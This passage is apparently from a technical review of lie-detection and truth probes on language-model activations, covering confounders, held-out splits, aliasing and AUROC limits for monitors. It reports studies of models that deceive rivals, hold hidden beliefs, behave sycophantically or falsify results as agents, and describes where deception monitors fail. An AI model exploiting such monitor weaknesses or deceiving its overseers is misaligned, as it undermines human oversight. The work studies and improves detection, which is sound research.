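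The probe made two kinds of errors on simple statements. It misclassified about 200 statements about cities, all of them false. The direction G ranked true and false city statements perfectly, so only the cut-off failed to carry over. On statements about inventors, the ranking was poor. One example is "Gideon Sundback did not live in the U.S.", and an 8-billion-parameter model may not have learned where Sundback lived.

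After removing G and P from the activations, the researchers could still train a direction that separated true from false statements about cities, but that direction didn't work on other topics. So the activations also contain features that correlate with truth in only one topic, and a probe trained on a single topic will partly learn those features.

### From statements to other tasks

All of these datasets consist of plain factual sentences, but a 2024 comparison of eight probing methods used more varied material. It tested about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, one for each combination of method, layer and training dataset. The 18 test datasets ranged from number comparisons to questions about the sentiment of a passage. Its measure, recovered accuracy, is a probe's accuracy on a new dataset as a percentage of the accuracy that probes trained on that dataset can reach. Of the probes from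 the middle and later layers, 36% had a recovered accuracy above 80%, and the best one averaged 92.8%.

These percentages can mislead because they depend on the best accuracy for each dataset. Recovering 80% on a two-choice dataset means an accuracy of 0.76 if the best is 0.95, but if the best is only 0.62, random guessing recovers 81%. The pattern of transfer is more informative, because the datasets formed three clusters that matched the three earlier papers they came from, each of which phrased its prompts differently. Probes appear to transfer better when the format stays the same, even if the subject changes.

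More varied training data may help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on more than 40 datasets and tested it across tasks and domains. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Liu and colleagues' probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new data, while the probe trained on the whole collection generalised robustly. Liu and colleagues take this as support for the view that a universal boundary between correct and incorrect outputs "may indeed exist".

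*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* looks more closely at which transfers succeed, using a main dataset with five types of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. On Llama-3.3-70B, linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on the type they were trained on and also worked well on the other four. Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the true and the false statements for four of the types, so those types could share habits of phrasing that helped the probes transfer, and the paper acknowledges that its data may contain such cues. The ethical statements come from an older dataset, so shared phrasing is a less likely explanation for transfer between them and the other types.

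The same probes failed almost completely on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. One was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a note in which a user claims expertise and names an answer, and collected the cases in which the model switched to that answer. The models' later training seems to matter here, because probes trained on ordinary true and false statements reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

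The other failure can't show whether the model represents factual truth, because "true" means different things in the two datasets. In one, the prompt contains the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", and true statements count as lies because the user expects false ones. The labels are therefore the reverse of literal truth. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, and a probe trained on its labels should do badly on ordinary statements, as it did (about 0.28).

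Probes can also do worse when the lies are produced in a different way. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they output. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four detectors did better on the more capable ones. On the trained models, the performance of both probes and a detector based on output probabilities dropped sharply. The fourth detector, which reads the model's written reasoning, still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though Cooney notes that the way the hidden beliefs were verified partly favoured it. The study tested the detection of lies rather than the truth of statements, but it shows that steady improvement on one kind of data doesn't guarantee transfer to another.

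### One probe for everything

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* takes the success of the probe trained on all its domains as evidence that a domain-general truth direction exists. I don't think the joint probe shows this by itself. Suppose that each domain d has its own truth feature f_d, of length 1 and at right angles to all the others, so that activations in that domain are

x = domain average + t·f_d

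If the probe is the sum of the features of all K domains, w = f_1 + f_2 + … + f_K, then the score in every domain is a constant plus t, and every true statement outscores every false one from the same domain. A single direction therefore works in every domain, even though no two domains share anything. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, which leaves plenty of room for such a combination. The paper raises this possibility when it discusses why its general direction steered the model poorly. On factual questions, pushing Llama-8B's activations along domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones on average, while pushing along the general direction slightly reduced it.

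Training a probe on all domains but one would better show whether it has found a feature that all domains share or a sum of separate features. A sum performs at chance on the held-out domain, whose feature it lacks, while a shared feature still works. *Truth is Universal* runs this test on its six topics, and Liu and colleagues test across tasks for the same reason.

Other researchers have compared the probes' directions instead of their scores. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* found that probes for different tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions, which suggests that each task has its own kind of truth. But the angle between two probes can mislead, because it gives full weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. For example, two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite.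 But if the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the probes' scores have a correlation of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, so they rank statements in a similar order.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* therefore weights the comparison by the variance in the test data:

similarity = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This measure accounts for 98% of the variation in how well probes transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It undermines the argument from perpendicular directions, but it explains less than the 98% suggests. The formula is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on that data is nearly perfect, agreeing with its scores is almost the same thing as agreeing with the labels.

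### What a failed transfer can mean

When a probe fails on new data, it may have learned a shortcut or a truth feature that exists only in the training domain. The model may also not encode the new facts, in which case even a perfect probe would fail.

A probe's accuracy can drop sharply on a new topic just because the model has learned fewer of the facts. If a probe correctly classifies 95% of the statements whose truth the model has learned and 50% of the others, its accuracy is 0.95k + 0.5(1 − k), where k is the share of statements whose truth the model has learned. Accuracy is therefore 0.95 on a topic where the model has learned all the facts and 0.725 on one where it has learned half. That drop looks like a failure to generalise, even though the probe hasn't changed.

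Researchers can check whether the model has the information by training a fresh probe on part of the new data and testing it on the rest. Marks and Tegmark include a comparison of this kind. The fresh probe can pick up shortcuts in the new data, so researchers also need a text-only baseline.

| Fresh probe on the new data | Text-only baseline on the new data | What the old probe's failure suggests |
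|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Near chance | The model doesn't know these facts, or this layer doesn't encode their truth in a form the probe can read |
| High | Near chance | The model represents something like truth here, and the old probe doesn't pick it up |
| High | High | Nothing definite, since the fresh probe may be reading the wording |

It also helps to question the model directly about the facts and repeat the transfer test on those it gets right across several phrasings. If the old probe's accuracy recovers on those facts, the transfer failure was due to missing knowledge.

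In the second row of the table, the old probe may have learned either a shortcut or a real but local truth feature. Tests that stay in the old domain but break the suspected shortcut can help distinguish the two. Testing on more new domains can't, because both fail there. Negated statements about familiar cities work well. A model that has learned that Lima is in Peru has the fact it needs to judge "The city of Lima is not in Peru", and the topic and vocabulary are unchanged, so neither a missing fact nor a new subject can explain a failure. A small model may still fail to apply the "not", which a new probe trained on negated statements would reveal. If the old probe passes every such test in its own domain and still fails outside it, a domain-specific truth feature becomes the better explanation, although an unsuspected shortcut can't be ruled out.

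Researchers can also test a probe by shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark did this with LLaMA-2-13B while it judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. A logistic regression probe trained on cities scored 0.13, and a mass-mean probe trained on cities and their negations scored 0.85, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. So good transfer doesn't show that the model uses the direction a probe has found. A large effect doesn't prove that the direction represents truth either, since a mass-mean probe trained to separate likely from unlikely text, with no true or false statements, scored 0.70.

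### What each kind of split leaves shared

| Held out | What the training and test data may still share |
|---|---|
| Template | The facts themselves, the entities, the polarity, and the method for making false statements |
| Relation | Entities, polarity, style, and the method for making false statements |
| Topic | Polarity, style, the method for making false statements, and the kind of fact that people find easy to label |

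Holding out a template tests very little if the same facts appear in both the training and test sets, because rewordings of a fact are near-copies that can leak its label. All wordings of a fact should therefore be in the same split. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that probes get worse as statements are reworded. The probe may depend on surface form, or the model itself may recover the fact less reliably from an unusual sentence. Training a new probe on the reworded statements would help distinguish these explanations.

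When every relation has its own template, as in Wu and Wei's truth dataset, a probe's low score on a held-out relation could come from the new relation or the new wording. Researchers can separate the two with sentence frames that fit any relation, such as "Country of Lima: Peru" and "Birthplace of Marie Curie: Warsaw". They can train a probe on countries in this frame, then test it on new countries in an ordinary sentence, on birthplaces in the same frame, and on birthplaces in an ordinary sentence. If the probe fails only the two tests with ordinary sentences, the new wording caused the failures. If it fails both birthplace tests but passes the country test, the new relation caused them.

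Holding out a topic changes the entities and usually the relation and template, so a good score on a new topic is stronger evidence than a good score on either of the other splits. But the test statements often have the same polarity as the training data, and the same people often made the false statements for every topic in the same way, by swapping in a value from another row. Adding negated statements fixes the first problem, and testing on a list from a different source can fix the second. A harder problem is that researchers can only use statements they can reliably label, which, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, means statements whose truth they can establish themselves. On such statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed" and with "true and easy to verify online", whichever topic the test holds out.

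## Confounders that no held-out split removes

A grouped split exposes only features that stop predicting truth when the group changes. Suppose some other feature matches truth in 90% of statements for every city, template, relation and topic. A probe that reads only this feature has an AUROC of 0.90, the same as the lookup table of entities. The table fell to 0.50 on new names, but this probe keeps its score whichever group the researcher holds out.

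The score changes only on statements where the feature and truth disagree. As with negated statements, suppose a probe puts weight a on truth and weight b on the confounder. When the two agree, the probe's output depends only on a + b, so no split of those statements can separate the weights. When they disagree, the output depends only on a − b, and the AUROC is above 0.5 if a is larger than b and below 0.5 if it is smaller. A high score on such a test doesn't mean that b is zero. A probe with a = 1 and b = 0.8 passes, but it could still fail on facts that the model represents less clearly, where the truth signal is weaker.

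### Likelihood

The likelihood of a statement is the probability a language model assigns to its text, calculated by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. "The city of Lima is in Peru" and "The city of Lima is in Japan" differ only in the last word. A model that has learned where Lima is will give "Peru" a higher probability than "Japan", so the true statement will have the higher likelihood. Likelihood therefore correlates with truth on any topic where the model has learned the facts.

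Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability under LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation was strongly positive for affirmative statements and strongly negative for negated ones.

| Dataset | Correlation with truth | AUROC of likelihood alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | Above 0.99 |
| Negated cities | −0.63 | 0.13 |
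| Negated Spanish words | −0.89 | Below 0.01 |

The sign flips because "not" barely changes the model's predictions. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B still assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although that completion makes the sentence false.

The last column converts each correlation r into an AUROC, assuming that half the statements are true and that log probabilities are normally distributed with the same standard deviation for true and false statements. The two means are then d = 2r/√(1 − r²) standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is Φ(d/√2). On this estimate, a probe that used only likelihood would transfer almost perfectly from cities to Spanish words, although the two datasets share no topic, template or vocabulary. Testing the probe on negated statements would immediately reveal that it tracks likelihood rather than truth.

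Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likelihood, using 10,000 texts that state no facts and end in either the most probable token or the 100th most probable token. These probes were accurate on the Spanish words but did worse than chance on datasets where likelihood and truth diverge. The probes trained on truth often did well on those datasets, so they can't have relied on likelihood alone.

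Negation is a limited test, however, because it also reverses the match between subject and object that explained the polarity results. A failure on negated statements therefore doesn't show which of the two features the probe had learned. Negation also leaves other confounders in place. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, but it is also commonly believed and easy to check.

Researchers can also control the model's training data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a toy world in which every subject has one correct attribute, but random noise replaces it in a small share of examples. Each example contains two subject–attribute pairs that tend to be true or false together, so a model can predict the second attribute better if it encodes whether the first is true. True and false examples became linearly separable even though they did not differ in style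 or topic. But likelihood is probably still a confounder, because the correct attribute is the one that most often follows its subject.

### Characters who deny the facts

Chat models learn to answer truthfully, so a true answer is usually also the likely one and the one that follows the instructions. In role-play, the answer that is likely and follows the instructions can be false. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma models play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered 1,486 yes–no questions, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant, for 8,916 answers in total. One of the researchers checked by hand that the assistant's answers were right and that the character's answers contradicted them.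 An answer counts as true if it agrees with what the model says as an ordinary assistant, so a probe has to flag falsehoods that the character sincerely believes.

In these data, the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) reveals the label, because every false answer follows a character's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's. Holding out characters or questions doesn't remove this shortcut. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt, as if the model had given each of them in that role. In this shared-persona condition, a probe can't use the prompt to tell the answers apart, but the true answer now goes against the prompt and is the less likely of the two.

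Three more test sets were built to find out what the probes had learned instead of truth. In each set, truth conflicts with one confounder.

| Set against truth | Example | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz rewards wrong answers, and earlier rounds contain many of them. Is 11 a prime number? | Yes | No |
| Persona belief | The model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. The reply may agree with her or not. | 42 | 13 |
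| Instruction compliance | What is 7 + 6? The answer must stand in square brackets. | (13) | [11] |

In the likelihood set, the model assigned the false answer a higher probability in every pair. In the compliance set, some questions require round brackets instead, so bracket shape doesn't reveal the label.

They tested eight earlier probes, all linear, whose main difference is their training data. One of the eight appears in two versions, with and without the format of a chat. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

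| Training data | Own prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
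| Role-plays with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
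| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When each answer followed its own prompt, most of the earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. Under the shared prompt, the probe trained on "honest" and "dishonest" instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, and the one trained on "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

Out-of-place text can't be the main reason that the two probes with the largest drops fail in the shared-persona condition, even if that condition attributes to the character an answer it would not have given. An unusual context can still change a probe's score. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put other sentences before the one they were probing and found that even unrelated ones often changed the result. Von Klinski and colleagues checked whether out-of-place text explained the failures by placing both answers after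 the assistant's prompt, where one of them is equally out of place. The two probes then scored 0.819 and 0.991.

### What the compliance scores mean

The compliance test gave the most uniform result. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, including the two trained on plain factual statements, which scored 0.070 and 0.105. The remaining probe scored 0.956, but this hardly counts as a success because the same probe scored 0.196 on answers under their own prompts and 0.000 on persona belief.

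The first probe in the table fails here even though its training statements contained no instructions to obey. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that later training teaches models to treat honesty as a rule to follow, so dishonesty and rule-breaking may look alike in the activations. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe detects whether a reply is right as a whole. "(13)" gives the right sum but is the wrong reply to a request for square brackets, so such a probe would rank the answers backwards. The wrong bracket is probably also an unlikely token, so a probe that tracks likelihood could make the same error.

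The same two probes scored 0.982 and 1.000 on the likelihood test. That fits their training on both affirmative and negated statements, which largely breaks the link between likelihood and truth. But the quiz states the correct answer along with each question, so a probe could pass just by detecting whether the reply repeats that answer.

Part of the first probe's weakness comes from reading the last token of the answer, not from confounders. With the same plain training statements, reading the marker that ends the model's turn instead raised its shared-persona score from 0.607 to 0.898, but raised its compliance score only from 0.070 to 0.164. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also suggests that the chat format by itself does little harm. A probe trained on plain text still separated true from false statements in a chat, and only its cut-off shifted.

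### Training against the confounder

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on the chat version of the plain statements plus "forced-opposite" examples, in which the system prompt orders the model always to answer "No" and the user asks a question such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?". Both answers appear in the training data with their factual labels, so "Yes" is labelled true even though it disobeys the system prompt. The model gave the obedient answer, "No", more than 99% of the probability, so the false answer was also the more likely one.

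The forced-opposite rows make up only a third of the training data, but even a minority of such rows can remove a confounder, provided that the activations represent truth clearly in them. A probe with weight a on truth and b on compliance classifies the ordinary rows correctly when a + b is positive and the forced-opposite rows correctly when a − b is positive. Logistic regression with a weak penalty tends towards the weights that make the smaller of these two values as large as possible relative to the overall size of the weights, which means b = 0. A mass-mean probe would keep a third of its weight on compliance, by the same calculation as for negated statements.

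The new probe scored 0.976 in the shared-persona condition and 1.000 on all three confounder tests. A version that used only the earlier probes' cities and Spanish words scored almost the same, with 0.975 in the shared-persona condition and 1.000 on the confounder tests, so the gain comes from the forced-opposite examples rather than the extra topic.

Von Klinski and colleagues note that the perfect scores are unsurprising because they designed the training data to separate truth from these confounders. The shared-persona condition is more informative, because none of its characters appeared in the probe's training data. But that condition also separates truth from obedience and likelihood, so it doesn't test for a confounder that nobody had thought of.

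They also expect that many more confounders exist, and the results for the other models support this. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but 0.171 in the shared-persona condition. Something other than the three named features must have caused the failure, or those features cause it only in combination. The new probe did better on the Gemma models, at 0.900 and 0.988, though on Gemma 3 27B it dropped to 0.693 for one character, a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

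### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the training labels alone can make a deception probe score below chance. Several earlier studies report such scores, which can be taken as evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth. In Jayabahu's experiment, the system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A speaker then asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

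| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

The model replies with one of two letters, whose meanings change from trial to trial, so the letter itself doesn't give away the bit.

In conversations with allies, the labels for the secret bit and for the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained only on these conversations gets the same weights from either set of labels, and testing it on held-out ally conversations can't show which of the two it detects. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

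With rivals, the two labels are exact complements. The two groups that the AUROC compares therefore swap places, and since ties count half either way,

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

A truth score of 0.2 is therefore a score of 0.8 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels, so it holds for any model and probe. As with negated statements, a score near 0 is evidence of a strong signal.

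Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards for deceiving rivals until it answered every rival falsely. At the last layer, a probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones, averaged over three training runs, which means it scored 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Because this model always gives the prescribed answer, the data can't show whether the probe detects the answer the model is supposed to give or the one it is about to give.

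The remedy is to train on a mixture of ally and rival conversations, with the secret bit as the label throughout. The secret bit and the prescribed answer then disagree in about half the rows, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer gets those rows wrong. Adding negated statements to affirmative ones works the same way, with "not" in the role of the rival. Probes trained on the mixture scored 1.000 on rival conversations in all three runs. They also scored 1.000 in the other nine configurations where the paper compares the two kinds of training, while probes trained only on ally conversations scored between 0.000 and 0.969.

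The comparison doesn't show how much of this gain comes from separating the labels, because the mixture also contained about twice as many examples. Training on the mixture also requires labelled cases of deception, which the developer of a monitor may not have. The prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. However, no model in that version deceived rivals reliably.

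Training a new probe for every condition can create a similar illusion. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and, for each wording, trained a probe only on conversations with allies. The probes' scores on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14 wordings. For the wording with the lowest score, both the new probe and the fixed one were perfect on held-out ally conversations, but the new probe scored 0.080 on rival conversations and the fixed one scored 0.986 on the same conversations.

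### The model's own opinion

Models often give wrong answers without intending to deceive, so a probe for correct answers may detect only whether the model judges its answer correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated correctness from the model's own judgement on mathematics problems and questions about actors in films. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. Lu kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question, asked the model whether it believed each of them, and kept only the confident replies. The probes read the last token of the answer, before this second question.

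Correct answers that the model rejects and incorrect answers that it endorses can show whether a probe detects correctness or the model's opinion. A probe for correctness should rank the correct answers higher, and a probe for the model's opinion should rank the incorrect ones higher. Lu fitted mass-mean probes to correctness labels alone in one domain, either mathematics or films, and tested them on such answers in the other. In all eight comparisons, the probes ranked the incorrect answers higher. Good transfer between the two domains therefore doesn't show that a probe detects correctness.

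This result is limited to questions that each model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. A model may not have known the correct answers to these questions, in which case its activations contained no better signal for a probe to find. The model's opinion is a confounder for a monitor that has to detect errors the model believes, but it is the right target for a lie detector.

### Building a test that separates them

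A test set in which truth and the confounder always disagree shows only which of them the probe weights more. A set with all four combinations shows both weights. Suppose a probe gives these average scores:

| | Obedient | Disobedient |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | −1 |
| False | 1 | −2 |

Within each column, true answers score one point higher than false ones, so the probe responds to truth. The AUROC within a column can't come from obedience, because every answer in the column is equally obedient. Within each row, obedient answers score three points higher than disobedient ones, so comparing only true, disobedient answers with false, obedient ones (−1 against 1) makes the probe look inverted.

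Such a set has to contain enough rows in which the two features disagree. If they agree in a fraction γ of the rows, N rows contain N(1 − γ) disagreements. Jayabahu uses 25 disagreements as a bare minimum, which requires 100 rows at γ = 0.75, 500 at 0.95 and 2,500 at 0.99, and is impossible to reach at γ = 1.

For probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions, the model's behaviour determines γ. The label records which instruction the model received, and the researcher hopes that it also records whether the model lied. If each question appears once with each instruction, and the deceptive one calls for a lie, then

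γ = ½[(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive one]

In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one. So γ, the average rate at which the model followed the instruction, is ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785. Lying can be distinguished from having received the deceptive instruction only in the rows where the model disobeyed, about one in five. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so it produced no such rows.

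No labelled test set can separate truth from what its labellers believe, so this method cannot remove that one confounder. The closest thing to an exception is a test set of calculations that nobody has done yet but that a computer can check. The model must be able to work out each answer itself, because otherwise its activations will contain no information about the truth for the probe to find.

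## What AUROC and accuracy show, and what they hide

Accuracy depends on the threshold and on the share of test statements that are true. A probe that calls every statement true has an accuracy of 0.90 when 90% of the statements are true, but 0.50 on a balanced test set. AUROC requires no threshold, and because it compares true statements with false ones, adding more true statements of the same kind changes it only by chance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, uses AUROC as its main metric because its aim is to measure how well activations separate truthful from deceptive cases, and it leaves strict limits on false alarms to future work. AUROC suits that aim, although a single value can still mislead.

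### Pooled and within-topic scores

Suppose 80% of the statements on topic A are true, 20% of those on an equally large topic B are true, and a probe reads only the topic. It gives every statement about A a score of 1 and every statement about B a score of 0. The comparisons between true and false statements fall into four groups:

| True statement from | False statement from | Share of comparisons | Credit for each |
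|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.16 | ½ |
| B | B | 0.16 | ½ |
| A | B | 0.64 | 1 |
| B | A | 0.04 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.64 = 0.80. Within each topic all scores are tied, so the AUROC there is 0.50, and the probe can't tell a true statement about A from a false one.

Making half the statements in each topic true removes this inflation, since a probe that detects only the topic then scores 0.50 on the pooled data too. But most comparisons are still between statements on different topics. With ten balanced topics of equal size, only a tenth of the comparisons are between statements on the same topic.

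Pooling can also make a good probe look mediocre. Suppose a probe gives these scores, with equal numbers of statements in each cell:

| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 0 |
| False | 1 | −1 |

Within each topic, every true statement scores higher than every false one, so both AUROCs are 1. In the pooled data, the true statements about B score below the false ones about A. These pairs make up a quarter of all true-false pairs, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 1.5, fitted on A, classifies A perfectly but labels every statement about B false, so its accuracy on B is 50%.

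Within-topic AUROC is better evidence of whether activations separate true from false statements, but a monitor that applies one threshold to all topics needs scores that still separate them when the topics are pooled. An average over topics can also hide large differences between them. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested truth probes on answers to medical exam questions. Holding out whole specialties lowered the AUROC by only 0.03 on average, but the AUROC for individual specialties ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology.

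### Thresholds on new data

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes for five models to detect harmful requests, using a broad mixture of harmful and harmless ones, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful requests. On new requests of this broad kind, the AUROC was at least 0.996. He then tested the same probes and thresholds on 70 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic. The harmful request scored higher in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but the scores of the two groups overlapped, and the pooled AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.86. The thresholds also failed on these pairs, since they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

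Fitting new thresholds on other pairs helped only partly, and error rates were still 23% to 33%. Scores from different pairs overlapped so much that no single threshold worked well.

Truth probes have similar trouble with thresholds. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite 500 exam questions and their answers in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet language. They trained probes on the textbook style. For one of their four models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. The probes' predicted probabilities also differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.34, and refitting the logistic curve on labelled examples reduced this gap to about 0.14. Refitting doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't improve the AUROC.

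*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) tests a different correction for safety probes, which replaces each score with its rank among the scores of harmless examples from the same source. For a truth probe, a researcher would rank each statement's score among the scores of known true statements on the same topic. This method needs labelled examples from every new source, which a monitor may not have.

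Thresholds sometimes transfer between datasets. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), using a threshold from another dataset lowered performance by at most 0.028 for methods that score single claims. These methods aren't probes, but the result shows that researchers need to measure threshold transfer instead of assuming it fails.

### High AUROC, many misses

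A monitor usually has to keep false alarms rare, and AUROC gives little weight to the part of the curve where the false alarm rate is low. Suppose a monitor for false statements rates 2 of 100 true statements as more suspicious than every false one, and the other 98 as less suspicious than every false one. The AUROC is 0.98. But if the monitor may flag only 1% of true statements, it catches no false statements, because it would have to flag both of the suspicious true ones first. At a limit of 2%, it catches every false statement.

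*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the runs with falsification, and at 1% it detected 18.9%. If both groups of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would imply detection rates of about 79% and 71%. The comparison is loose because false alarms are counted per turn and detections per run, but it suggests that a few neutral turns had very high scores.

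The share of false statements doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect what fraction of a monitor's warnings are wrong. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 statements, of which 100 are false, and its AUROC is 0.90 with normally distributed scores. If its threshold is set to flag 1% of true statements, it catches about 30 of the false statements and flags 99 true ones, so about three quarters of its warnings are wrong.

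For this reason, *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports both AUROC and the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate, including on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Measuring that share reliably requires a large test set. With 200 true statements, a 1% limit allows two false alarms, so one or two unusual statements can determine the result.

### Other ways to score a probe

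| Measure | Needs a threshold | Depends on the share of true statements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Yes | Rewards always choosing the more common label |
| Matthews correlation | Yes | Yes | Hard to compare between datasets with different shares |
| Accuracy within minimal pairs | No | No | Can be perfect when no common threshold works |
| Share of an AUROC gap recovered | No | No | Depends on the chosen ends of the gap |

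The Matthews correlation is the correlation between predicted and actual labels. With TP and TN for the true and false statements that the probe labels correctly, FP for false statements called true, and FN for true ones called false,

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

On a test set of 90 true and 10 false statements, a probe that calls everything true has an accuracy of 0.90 and, by convention, an MCC of 0. A probe that mislabels five statements of each kind also has an accuracy of 0.90, but its MCC is 0.44. MCC is more informative than accuracy here, but it depends on the ratio of true to false statements. A probe that correctly labels 90% of true statements and 90% of false ones has an MCC of 0.80 on balanced data and 0.62 on the 90/10 set.

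Accuracy within minimal pairs is the share of pairs in which the true statement scores higher, with ties counting half. Topic and subject can't affect it, because both statements in a pair share them. In the example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the within-pair accuracy is 1, although the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They then tested whether probes trained on Alice's prompts still found the correct answer on Bob's. Their measure, like Garg's recovered share, is the fraction of the gap between a floor and a ceiling that a probe recovers, here in AUROC.

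The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts with correct labels. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict his wrong answers and scored against the correct answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions.

Because this floor comes from another probe rather than from the text, a probe could recover the whole gap without beating a text-only baseline. The floor can also be below chance, because Bob's errors are systematic. On a dataset of squared numbers, the floor was 0.26 and the ceiling 0.82, so random guessing would recover (0.50 − 0.26)/(0.82 − 0.26), or 43%, of the gap. Garg advises reporting the raw score when the floor is well below chance.

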